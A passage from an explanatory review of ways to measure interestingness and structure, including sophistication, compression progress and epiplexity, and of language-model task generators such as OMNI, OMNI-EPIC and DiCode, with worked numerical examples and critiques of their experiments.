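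Hernández-Orozco and colleagues respond with a stricter definition, *strong open-ended evolution*, which requires that complexity keep growing and never fall far below a level it has already reached. The permitted drop may grow, but more slowly than the complexity. The list of strings fails this test. Most strings of 999 bits have a complexity near 999, but the string that follows the last of them is a thousand zeros, which a very short program can print. These drops get deeper as the strings get longer.

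### Low scores for both order and randomness

The stricter definition needs a measure on which random strings score low. One candidate is *sophistication*, which Koppel introduced in 1988. In its simplest version, the sophistication of a string x is the complexity of the simplest set S in which x is a typical member:

min K(S), such that K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c

The condition means that, even for someone who knows the set, there is no way to specify x that is much shorter than giving its position in a list of the members. A string of a thousand zeros is the only member of a set that is easy to describe. A thousand coin tosses are typical of the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which is also easy to describe, even though picking out one member takes 1,000 bits. Both strings therefore have low sophistication. A page of English is typical only of a set such as "plausible pages of English", and describing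 that set would presumably require a good deal of grammar and vocabulary.

*Logical depth*, which Charles Bennett proposed in 1988, counts the steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce the string. A string of zeros takes few steps, and so does a string of coin tosses, because its shortest program essentially contains the whole string and only has to copy it out. A deep string has a short description but takes a long computation to produce. Finzi and colleagues note that later work showed the two ideas to be equivalent in a certain technical sense.

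Using sophistication and two related measures, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that a computable system can pass through complex states, but that finding them involves undecidable computations. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it, such as determining whether a given program will ever stop. They also prove that a decidable system can't keep increasing its complexity without large drops, so any system that meets the strong definition must be undecidable. Such systems exist, and the paper describes one that Chaitin first proposed. But researchers can't build a filter that reliably picks out the sophisticated products of an evolving system.

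The proof covers systems with infinitely many possible states, which no computer has. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) propose a score, Ω, that a computer can calculate from a finite run. Ω is zero for a system that settles into one cycle of states and for novelty that never recurs. It rises when the system keeps entering several long-lasting cycles. They tested it on networks of 100 randomly wired on-off switches, each running for a million steps. Among uniform networks with few connections, the highest scores went to those that occasionally switched at random between several ready-made sets of rules, which sounds closer to reshuffling than to invention. López-Díaz and colleagues describe Ω as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, not a test for it.

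### Compression progress

Sophistication is a property of the string, whoever looks at it. Schmidhuber instead rewarded a change in how well a particular observer can compress what it has seen. The observer stores its whole history h and keeps trying to improve its compressor. The reward for an improvement is the number of bits it saves:

r = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h)

Both terms measure the same history, so the reward doesn't rise just because the observer has seen more. In the example below, C includes the length of the compressor itself.

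Suppose the observer has recorded 100 positions of a falling ball at ten bits each, or 1,000 bits, and then discovers the law of falling bodies. Writing the law into the compressor takes 150 bits, after which each position needs only two bits for the measurement error. The total falls to 150 + 200 = 350 bits, so the discovery earns a reward of 650. Another hundred positions add 200 bits to the history but earn nothing, because the compressor doesn't improve. A thousand frames of static also earn nothing, because they take 4,096,000 bits both before and after the observer tries to compress them. A new arrangement of the cutlery earns nothing either, once the observer knows how swapping works.

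Rewarding compression progress is close to rewarding falling prediction error, because the number of bits needed to store an outcome equals its surprise. It therefore has the same limitation, in that an observer that has not yet found the law of falling bodies cannot tell from its lack of progress whether such a law exists.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

Neither sophistication nor Kolmogorov complexity limits how long the shortest program can run. Finzi and colleagues think this is why both measures fail to describe what real learners can get out of data. Their main example is a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly above 256 bits. But anyone who lacks the seed and has a realistic amount of computing time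 can't distinguish a good generator's output from a million coin tosses.

Finzi and colleagues show that sophistication can't be repaired by adding a time limit in the obvious way. Sophistication can also be defined in terms of programs, where one part of a string's description is the "model" and the rest is data for the model to work on. With a time limit, a tiny general-purpose interpreter with a built-in timeout can serve as the model for every string, and the data can hold everything else. All strings then have roughly the same, trivial sophistication.

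*Epiplexity* (short for epistemic complexity) avoids this by describing a probability distribution instead of a single string. Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. Among all programs that can both generate samples and calculate probabilities within that limit, take the one with the shortest total description of the data:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to store the data with its help. The program may contain a rule only if the rule saves more bits than it costs to write down. The two terms at the minimum then have separate names:

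S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity
H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable to it. For static, the best program gives each pixel even odds, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the entropy is 4,096 bits per frame. For a dataset that is either 010101… or 101010…, both are small. For the pseudorandom generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, the entropy is almost the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant. This fits the idea that noise is relative to the observer, since anyone who holds the seed could predict the same output fully.

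Limiting an observer's computing time can also make something simple count as structured. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, dated 2025 (presumably a slip for 2026), gives the example of all mathematical proofs that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. A short program can define this collection by listing all strings and keeping those that pass the check, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Epiplexity rules out this kind of listing program, which made Kolmogorov complexity grow so easily, because it is too slow for any realistic observer to use to predict proofs. Such an observer would do better with a longer program that contains the techniques mathematicians use again and again, and that length counts as epiplexity.

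Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that some random variables have an epiplexity that grows at least with the logarithm of their length. This guarantee is small, since doubling the length of the data adds only a constant number of bits to it. The proof also doesn't identify any particular dataset with this property. The case for large amounts of structure in real data therefore depends on measurements.

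### Three loss curves

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Simply counting the bits in a network's weights would overestimate what it has learned, because a large network has many weights even before training. Their simpler method uses the loss curve instead. The network predicts each piece of data zᵢ before training on it, and the loss is the number of bits of surprise. The estimate is

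S ≈ Σ [ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_end(zᵢ) ]

where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on zᵢ, and P_end is the network at the end. On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. It is the same sum that Bhaskara and Wang derived for Curiosity-Critic, with the errors measured in bits.

Suppose a network reads 10,000 characters in ten blocks of 1,000, and each character is one of 64 symbols. If it guesses blindly, it needs log₂ 64 = 6 bits per character. The figures below are invented to show the typical shapes.

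One text repeats the same sentence. The network's loss averages 1 bit per character over the first block, while it learns the sentence, and 0 afterwards. A second text consists of random passwords and keys, and the loss stays at 6. The third is structured, like program code or records of chess games, and the loss falls slowly from block to block: 5.5, 4.8, 4.3, 4.0, 3.7, 3.5, 3.3, 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0.

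| Text | First block | Last block | Area above final loss (structure) | Final loss × 10,000 (randomness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 1.0 | 0 | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| Random keys | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 60,000 bits |
| Structured text | 5.5 | 3.0 | 8,400 bits | 30,000 bits |

Kolmogorov complexity would rank the random keys first because they have the longest total description. Epiplexity ranks them last and puts the structured text first, because the network keeps learning from that text. A long text can still have little structure if the network learns all of it early, as it does with the repeated sentence.

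Finzi and colleagues point out that the estimate isn't a bound, because it is the difference between two upper bounds, and that nothing guarantees a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. They also use a more rigorous method, called requential coding, in which a "student" network trains on text that a "teacher" network generates. This method's estimate adds up how far the two networks' predictions differ at each step. A decoder could rebuild the student from a message about as long as that total.

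The simpler estimate is typically several times larger than the rigorous one, but the two tend to rank datasets in the same order. The rigorous estimate takes more computation. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), it requires about 2.33 times as many calculations as ordinary training when the two networks have the same design, while Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower in practice.

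### Cellular automata, hidden bits and photographs

Finzi and colleagues first tried the measure on elementary cellular automata, a very simple data source. Each automaton is a row of black or white cells that changes step by step, following one of 256 possible rules. The rule determines a cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and measured the structure in outcomes totalling 100 million cells.

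With rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks soon learned to predict the data perfectly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, the loss never fell, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was near zero, even though the rule is deterministic. With rule 54, which produces patterns that travel and collide, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. The three programs that generated the data were almost the same length and used the same amount of computation, so this ranking could not have been predicted from program length or computation.

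More computing power can also lower epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. As the computing budget grew, the direct networks learned more about how the travelling patterns behave, and epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, writing out the rows became the better method, probably because the network could then apply the rule repeatedly, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, because simulating the underlying physics would take too much computation.

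Hiding information can add structure. When the researchers removed up to five bits from the starting row of a rule 30 automaton, the network had to infer which starting rows were consistent with the outcome as it was revealed. The measured epiplexity increased with the number of hidden bits, although deleting bits hardly lengthens the program that generates the data. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery, where the author may just decide who did it but the reader has to infer it from the clues.

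For natural data, they trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures. (A token is one unit of data, here a character or a pixel.) The text had the most epiplexity and the pictures the least, although the pictures contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

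They extended the comparison to a trillion tokens by using published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with the size of the network and the amount of data. With unlimited computation, their formula for the structure in a dataset of D tokens is

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how the loss depends on the number of training tokens. A small β means that the network learns slowly and keeps learning for longer. Putting the constants they list into the formula, and converting the results to bits, gives the following figures.

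| One trillion tokens of | Structure (billion bits) | Randomness (billion bits) | Structure as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 | 3.3% |
| Images, as 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 | 4,800 | 0.3% |
| Video, as learned codes | 7.5 | 1,660 | 0.4% |
| Images, as 32 × 32 pixels | 5.0 | 3,330 | 0.2% |
| Images, as 8 × 8 pixels | 1.3 | 4,530 | 0.03% |

Text has about 18 times as much structure as 32 by 32 pixel images. But replacing pixels with learned codes, each of which summarises a patch of an image, almost triples the figure for images. The ratios therefore depend heavily on the unit of data, and a token of text isn't obviously comparable to a pixel. The ranking in the table is probably more reliable than the ratios.

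### Does structure transfer?

A large amount of structure would be more interesting if it helped a network with tasks it was not trained on. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer the moves that might have led to it. The second format was harder to predict and had more epiplexity, except at small computing budgets.

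They then gave networks trained on each format 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The networks did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the network trained on the position-first format was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The formats may explain part of this difference, because each example in the judging task starts with a position, as the position-first games do. In the other network's training data, a position appeared only at the end of a game, with no moves left to predict from it. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the puzzles started with moves, which should have favoured the other network, and it did no better on them.

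The paper's evidence on language models comes from Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that two of its authors had published with other colleagues in 2025. The method gives more weight to the parts of a training collection on which the loss is falling fastest, much as a curious agent might follow learning progress. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens, did better on seven language tasks with this method than with ordinary sampling. Finzi and colleagues calculated that the data it selected also had more epiplexity. The comparison included only two ways of selecting data, so it provides a single instance of higher epiplexity accompanying better performance.

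*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains a separate small model on each of five sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and scientific papers. The correlation between a source's epiplexity and its model's average score on seven tasks was 0.88, with a p-value of 0.05. The size of the trained weights had almost no correlation with the scores (0.01). But the 0.88 figure is imprecise because it is based on only five points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99.

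### Permutations for a beginner and for an expert

None of these experiments tests redundant variation like that of the cutlery drawer, where the learner has already mastered the rule, but the definition suggests what would happen.

Suppose a model is trained on a long list of random arrangements of ten different pieces in ten places. Untrained, it gives each piece an equal chance of being in each place and uses 10 × log₂ 10 = 33.2 bits per arrangement. Once it has learned that every piece appears exactly once, it uses only log₂ 3,628,800 = 21.8 bits. If the loss falls steadily between these values over 200 arrangements, the area between the loss curve and the final loss is 200 × 11.4 / 2, or about 1,140 bits, so the permutations have some structure for an untrained model. After that the loss stays flat, and even millions of further arrangements add only entropy.

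A learner that already knows the rule starts at 21.8 bits and stays there, so the area is zero. If the agent chooses the swaps itself, as in the first version of the example, no entropy remains for an expert either. Epiplexity therefore excludes redundant variation only if the measurement starts from what the learner already knows. Measured from scratch, every new collection of permutations would receive the same 1,140 bits.

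Finzi and colleagues provide the mathematics for this but do not test it. They define *conditional epiplexity*, the length of the best program when the observer already has other information, such as an existing model. They mention that it could be used to identify which additional data would be most useful to an already trained model, but say this is not a focus of the paper. The figures for the drawer, and the conclusion that permutations add nearly nothing for an expert, are inferences from the definition.

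Two later papers suggest the same thing, though neither tests it on permutations. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that simulated market data can lose their epiplexity once the learner has the simulator's code. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines "acquired epiplexity" as the new bits an agent gains about its environment during one episode.

The obvious experiment would be to continue training a language model on reworded versions of texts it already knows and measure the area under the loss curve above the final loss. That area might not be zero, because the loss would fall as the model adapted to a new layout or style, and the estimate would count that fall as structure.

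An agent would have more trouble using epiplexity as an intrinsic reward, because the measure describes a whole dataset and the final loss is unknown until training ends. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) similarly notes that, for training networks, neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally gives a signal that takes little compute for each small batch of data and that a network could directly learn to increase. Curiosity-Critic had to train a second network to estimate the final error for the same reason.

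### Structure of no use

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of what that structure is about. A model trained on high-epiplexity data may learn a lot that is irrelevant to the task it is later used for. They claim only that more structure gives a model more to reuse.

Memorised facts count as structure even when they are arbitrary. Suppose a directory lists a thousand people with random seven-digit telephone numbers, and a learner keeps looking up names at random. Each number takes log₂ 10,000,000 = 23.3 bits to encode until the learner has memorised it, and none afterwards. The area above the final loss is about 23,000 bits, nearly three times that of the structured text in the earlier example. This isn't a flaw in the estimate, because the shortest two-part description of a long enough record of lookups also puts the whole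 directory into the program. If the learner instead reads each entry only once, it never gets to use what it has memorised, and the same numbers count as random.

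## OMNI, a language model that screens out boring tasks

An agent that can fetch one piece of wood can soon learn to fetch two, three or ten. Even after the agent has dropped every task it can't learn, countless pointless tasks like these remain. Zhang and colleagues built OMNI (short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) to screen them out. They had given up on hand-written formulas for interestingness, so they used a language model, which is trained on vast amounts of human writing in which people often mention what they find interesting or boring. A *model of interestingness* is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model) prompted to identify which tasks people would find worth learning next.

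A year later, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had language models invent the tasks as well and write them as programs. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC relied on older models (GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus), so their mistakes are a poor guide to what newer models would do. But the weaknesses in how the researchers tested the two systems don't depend on the model.

### Progress on tasks

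In the earlier sections, learning progress mostly meant getting better at predicting observations. OMNI's agent receives a task, such as "collect wood", and its learning progress is the recent change in how often it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues adapted the calculation from a curriculum that Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues had built for Minecraft in 2021. At regular intervals they test the agent on every task, and for each task they do the following:

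1. They correct for luck. If the agent succeeds at a rate t and an agent acting at random succeeds at a rate t₀, the corrected rate is (t − t₀)/(1 − t₀). An agent that succeeds 60% of the time where random actions succeed 20% of the time gets 0.5.
2. They update two running averages. The fast average moves a tenth of the way towards the latest corrected rate, and the slow average then moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one.
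3. They stretch the low end of the scale with the function f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1), because an agent sees few successes on a hard new task and needs more practice there. A rise from 0 to 0.1 counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as only 0.015.
4. They take the absolute difference, |f(fast) − f(slow)|, as the learning progress.

Suppose the agent suddenly discovers how to do something, and its corrected success rate jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there.

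| Tests since the jump | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.005 |

The agent mostly practises tasks with high learning progress, so it would concentrate on this one for a while and then move on. Since learning progress is an absolute difference, it also rises when performance drops, so the agent returns to tasks it has begun to forget. An impossible task keeps both averages at zero, so its learning progress is zero. A task that depends on a coin toss settles at a constant success rate, so its learning progress also falls to about zero, apart from chance fluctuations.

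Collecting seven pieces of wood passes this filter because the agent's success rate rises with practice, and the calculation doesn't account for the agent already being able to collect one.

### Asking GPT-3 what is boring

OMNI therefore sorts the tasks a second time. It starts by putting the task with the highest success rate, say "collect wood", in the interesting set. GPT-3 receives this set as a list of things the agent does well and labels every remaining task as interesting or not. Tasks labeled as not interesting, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, go into the boring set. OMNI then takes the task with the highest success rate among those in neither set, perhaps placing a table, adds it to the interesting set and queries GPT-3 again. This continues until every task is in one of the two sets. OMNI repeats the sorting after each round of tests.

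The prompt describes a player in a game who wants to learn as many different skills as possible, and it includes three worked examples. In the first, the player can already collect wood. The correct answers label collecting two or three pieces as boring, and making a stone sword or placing a furnace as interesting.

OMNI keeps boring tasks available but multiplies their selection weights by 0.001. Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress. Without the filter, the agent would spend 90/105, or 86%, of its practice on boring tasks. The filter reduces the boring tasks' combined weight to 0.09, compared with 15 for the interesting ones, so they take up 0.6% of practice.

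### Fifteen skills and ninety repeats

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where the player gathers materials and makes tools that give access to further materials. Zhang and colleagues removed the enemies and the need for food, and counted the 15 tasks unrelated to survival as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 5 coal", and 1,023 impossible tasks, which they assumed the agent always failed. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, with ten runs per method. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

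They later tried two other kinds of boring task, in shorter runs of 30 million steps. Compound tasks join two of the 15, as in "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". Synonymous tasks reword a task, so "collect wood" becomes "gather wood". They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid of small rooms where an agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as opening a door and then picking up an object. The table shows the median number of tasks learned. The oracle is the same curriculum with labels the researchers wrote by hand instead of GPT-3's.

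| Tasks counted | Uniform choice | Learning progress | OMNI | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter with repeats, all 105 learnable tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 | – |
| – the 15 interesting ones | 3 | 9 | 14 | – |
| Crafter with repeats and compounds, all 210 | 6 | 67 | 96 | 101 |
| – the 15 interesting ones | 3 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Crafter with repeats and synonyms, all 630 | 80 | 302 | 307 | 389 |
| – the 90 interesting ones | 20 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
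| BabyAI, all 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 | – |

In the main experiment, learning progress alone handled the impossible tasks well but let the agent spend much of its time on repeats. OMNI raised the average success rate on the 15 interesting tasks from 52% to 78%. When Zhang and colleagues restored the enemies and the need for food, OMNI still did better, though they ran each method only three times.

OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks. Subtracting the medians gives about 68 (82 − 14), compared with 46 (55 − 9) for the agent that practised them freely. Making tools in Crafter often requires several pieces of the same material, so an agent that learns to make a pickaxe also learns to "collect 3 wood". The higher count is good evidence that the repeats were redundant for this agent, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is interesting.

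The gain in BabyAI was small in absolute terms. OMNI's agent learned 8 of the 1,364 tasks, twice as many as the agent that used learning progress alone, and its average success rate was 0.75%, compared with 0.59%. Most of the tasks were too hard for any of the agents to learn in the training time.

### Who decided what was boring

In the main Crafter experiment and in BabyAI, OMNI did about as well as the oracle, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. But the oracle reflects the opinions of Zhang and colleagues, who also created the boring tasks and wrote the examples in the prompt. Those examples labelled collecting two or three pieces of wood as boring for a player who can collect one, and GPT-3 had to apply this to coal, stone and iron. The result shows that GPT-3 could extend the researchers' rule to a hundred or so tasks, and that screening out boring tasks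 speeds up learning.

Screening out the repeats required little judgement, since a much simpler filter did it as well as GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues' replacement was essentially novelty search applied to sentences. It turned each task description into a list of numbers and grouped similar descriptions together. Once one task in a group was in the interesting set, the filter counted the others as boring.

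The filter that compares sentences did significantly worse when the boring tasks included compounds. It can rate "collect wood and stone" as more novel than "collect coal", because "collect coal" differs from "collect wood" by a single word. But for an agent that can already collect wood and stone, the compound adds little, while coal is new. The Crafter prompt printed by Zhang and colleagues contains no compound tasks, so GPT-3 couldn't have copied the answer from the examples. The compounds are therefore stronger evidence than the repeats are that a language model contributes something a distance measure doesn't.

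When the tasks included synonyms, GPT-3 wrongly labelled "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could collect wood. Most people would do the same, but the agent had no prior knowledge of English and received each task as an unordered set of words, so it still had to learn what "gather" meant. OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone, while the oracle, which treated synonyms of the 15 tasks as interesting, reached 389. After the researchers added to the prompt that the agent didn't know any language, OMNI learned 393.

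GPT-3 had judged the synonyms as if the agent knew English. The researchers could correct this because they knew how the agent read its tasks and had an oracle to compare with. In a less familiar setting, they might not have noticed the error. They also report early attempts in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 relabeled the synonyms after receiving success rates that showed the agent did worse on them. This would be a more general remedy, but they present only sample outputs.

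None of these experiments tests whether the model can recognise a good idea that is new to it. Crafter's 15 interesting tasks are standard steps in a game much like Minecraft, which people have written a great deal about. If collecting exactly seven pieces of wood opened a door to a new region, "collect 7 wood" would be the most valuable task on the list, but OMNI would still reduce its chance of selection a thousandfold. An agent that followed learning progress alone would practise the task and find the door much sooner.

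Zhang and colleagues expect that, in line with Goodhart's law, any model of interestingness will show flaws once something optimises against it, for instance if somebody trains a task generator to produce tasks the model labels interesting. They suggest continually correcting the model with human ratings. The Crafter and BabyAI experiments did not optimise against the model, because the list of tasks was fixed and the agent got no reward for the labels.

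### A kitchen without a list of tasks

In a final experiment, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself. The agent moved through a realistic simulated kitchen, where it could pick up, open, slice or fill things. GPT-4 received the tasks that the agent did well and those it couldn't do yet, suggested three new ones, and wrote success conditions that a program could check. This time the prompt contained no examples. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded more than 60% of the time.

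After a million steps, the agent had learned a median of 13 tasks with OMNI, 2 with learning progress alone and none with uniform choice. The other two methods drew their tasks from random sequences of up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, whereas OMNI's prompt also asked GPT-4 for tasks of suitable difficulty. OMNI's lead may therefore come mostly from choosing easier tasks. A fairer comparison would have used tasks that GPT-4 considered easy but boring.

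The paper's sample answer also raises doubts about GPT-4's judgment of which tasks are interesting. The agent in the sample can already find an apple, a knife and a potato, yet one of GPT-4's three suggestions is to find the coffee machine, which is much like collecting one more piece of wood.

### Tasks written as programs

The kitchen still limited GPT-4 to one room and a fixed set of objects. In OMNI-EPIC, each task is a Python program that builds a world in a physics simulator, rewards a robot for its progress and checks whether it has succeeded. Starting from three task descriptions, the system repeats a cycle:

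1. It picks a task at random from its archive and retrieves similar ones, five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed to learn.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. Claude 3 Opus writes the program, with up to five attempts at repairing errors.
4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive. If it finds the task boring, the system discards it.
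5. The robot trains for two million steps, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it had mastered. If it fails, the system can revise the task once. The task then enters the archive as learned or failed.

The second judgement is needed because the generator sees only a small part of the archive and may reinvent something from the rest. Faldor and colleagues compare this to researchers who work from the papers they know, then search the literature to check whether their idea is new.

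But GPT-4o's standard was lenient. Its prompt says a task can be interesting because it is novel, surprising, fun to watch, useful to people, or not too easy for the robot, and any one of these is enough. A copy of an old task with a heavier box could pass just by being hard enough. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, GPT-4o rejected 1 task out of 23, and the robot learned 16 of the other 22. The low rejection rate means either that the generator rarely proposed redundant tasks or that GPT-4o rarely rejected them.

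A longer run of 200 tasks better shows what the system produces. To save time, the robot didn't train, and the system assumed that the robot could master every task. The tasks branched out from the starting three into ball games, deliveries and journeys across moving platforms. In one group of tasks, the robot fetches something and brings it back. These tasks differ in their surroundings, in whether the robot fetches one object or several, and in whether the time limit is three minutes or five. Faldor and colleagues present these as interesting variations that may make an agent more adaptable. But in the Crafter experiment, asking for several objects instead of one made a task boring.

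Tasks with different stories can also require the robot to do similar things. In one task, it must clear a building site by sorting bricks, metal scraps and wooden planks into three bins while avoiding two moving vehicles. The robot can only drive, turn and jump. The program counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as sorted when it then touches the right bin. The robot could therefore complete the task by pushing boxes against other boxes. That might still be useful practice in planning a route, but nobody trained a robot on the task to test this.

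### Counting new tasks

Faldor and colleagues used two measures of success, one of which was diversity. To measure it, they turned each task's description and program into a point on a plane, with similar texts close together. They then divided the plane into a 50-by-50 grid and counted the squares that contained a task. OMNI-EPIC filled more squares than a version without an archive and a version with neither the requests for interesting tasks nor the second judgement. They report both differences as statistically significant (p < 0.05).

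Each method had only three runs. Even if every run of OMNI-EPIC beat every run of a rival, an exact form of the paper's test couldn't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, so the reported significance probably comes from an approximation. The ranking is still plausible, since it also held on coarser grids. The measure compares texts, which is a bigger problem, because a building site and a restaurant would probably land far apart on the plane even if the robot pushed boxes around in both. In the shorter runs, where robots did train, the differences were not always significant.

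The second measure extends an earlier one, ANNECS, which counts new environments that are neither too easy nor too hard and that the system eventually solves. Faldor and colleagues added the condition that a language model must rate the task as interesting compared with those already solved. The new count rose steadily throughout the five training runs and ended well above those of the other two versions. The researchers conclude that OMNI-EPIC kept creating meaningfully new tasks for as long as their resources allowed them to run it.

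For OMNI-EPIC, however, the added condition did not change the count, because every task the robot learned counted as interesting. The system had already discarded the tasks that GPT-4o labelled boring, so a similar check by a language model afterwards was unlikely to remove many more. The rising count shows that the robot kept learning tasks that had passed one model's filter. Independent evidence that those tasks were interesting would have to come from people, or from agents that got better at something else by practising them.

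Faldor and colleagues asked fifty people to watch videos of the robot and decide whether it had completed its task, but didn't ask them whether the tasks were interesting. The participants agreed with the program's assessment 72.7% of the time, which isn't obviously much better than chance. In the run with 16 successes out of 22, someone who answered "yes" every time would also have agreed in 72.7% of cases.

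In one of the more informative experiments, the robot learned a median of 63.2% of tasks when it started each one from an earlier skill, compared with 36.8% when it started from scratch. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks build on one another. Near-duplicate tasks would also produce this advantage, because a robot that has crossed one bridge has a head start on an almost identical one. But the advantage grew during the runs while the share of tasks learned fell, which is more consistent with increasingly difficult tasks than with near-duplicates.

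In another test, they replaced the generator's prompt with one that asked for interesting tasks without considering whether the robot could learn them. The robot learned none of them. The new prompt also asked for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder. Still, choosing interesting tasks was clearly not enough without keeping track of what the robot could do.

### Task generators in 2025 and 2026

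Later researchers have reused the second judgement outside robotics. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), a language model invents families of tasks to test what a language model can do, then decides whether each family is "interestingly new" compared with its closest neighbours in the archive. It should consider, among other things, how hard the tasks are and whether the model under test succeeded. An unexpected failure can therefore be a reason to keep a task that closely resembles an old one.

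*SENSEI* (2025) uses a vision-language model's judgements of what is interesting to guide an agent's exploration. In a simulation of a robot at a desk, the researchers compared these judgements with a hand-written oracle, which they describe as an upper bound without the noise in the model's answers. The oracle counts a state as interesting if, for example, a drawer is open, an object is moving or the robot's hand is almost touching a block. These conditions roughly cover the tasks the environment's designers had in mind, so, as in Crafter, a judge scores well by agreeing with people who already know what there is to do.

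Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, returned to learning progress and tried to make it work for very large sets of tasks. OMNI has to keep testing the agent on every task, which becomes too expensive when there are many thousands. MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict the agent's success rate on any goal from its description, and keeps older copies of this predictor. The learning progress on a goal is then

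|C_now(goal) − C_earlier(goal)|

where C is the predicted success rate. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success on one also raises the prediction for the others. In a text-based world of plants and animals, MAGELLAN was the only method that let the agent master a large and changing set of goals, apart from methods that relied on experts to group the goals in advance.

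MAGELLAN doesn't judge whether tasks are interesting, but it might still screen out some redundant ones. If learning to collect one piece of wood also teaches the agent to collect three, the predicted success rates for both tasks would rise together and then level off, and the agent would stop choosing either. "Gather wood" would cause less trouble than it did for GPT-3, because the predictor learns from the agent's own results and would lower its prediction if the agent kept failing. This is an inference from how the method works, since Gaven and colleagues did not test it on deliberately boring tasks. MAGELLAN also wouldn't screen out tasks that take practice to learn but lead nowhere.

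*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), which shares two authors with OMNI-EPIC, describes a generator without such a judge. The paper argues that earlier systems produced environments that were novel and learnable in isolation but did not arrange them into a progression. Its system, DiCode, has the fixed goal of mastering Craftax, a large survival game with dungeons and combat. A language model writes simplified or altered versions of the game as programs. It bases each new level on an earlier one that the agent completes at least half the time, and it also receives the agent's results in the full game. A level only has to run without errors to enter training.

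DiCode then scores levels by their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Agents trained with DiCode earned 17% more reward on average in Craftax than those trained with the best competing method, and sometimes won late fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won.

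Learnability is easier to calculate than learning progress but gives weaker protection against noise. A level that depends on a coin toss would always have a success rate of one half, which gives it the maximum learnability score, while its learning progress would fall to about zero. DiCode reduces this problem by spending a fifth of its training on the full game, so the agent always gets some practice at its actual goal. The full game also provides a test of whether the invented levels are useful. OMNI-EPIC had no such test because it was meant to continue without a final goal.

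*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) still describes how to generate new tasks that lead to continued progress as an open problem. It argues that a measure of interestingness should estimate how much compression progress something will make possible later, whereas Schmidhuber's reward counts the bits an observer has already saved. A first piece of wood is interesting by a forward-looking standard because it leads to tools, but a tenth usually isn't. The agent needs that estimate before it has made any tools, so it can't base the estimate on its own experience.

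## Language models that invent their own practice questions

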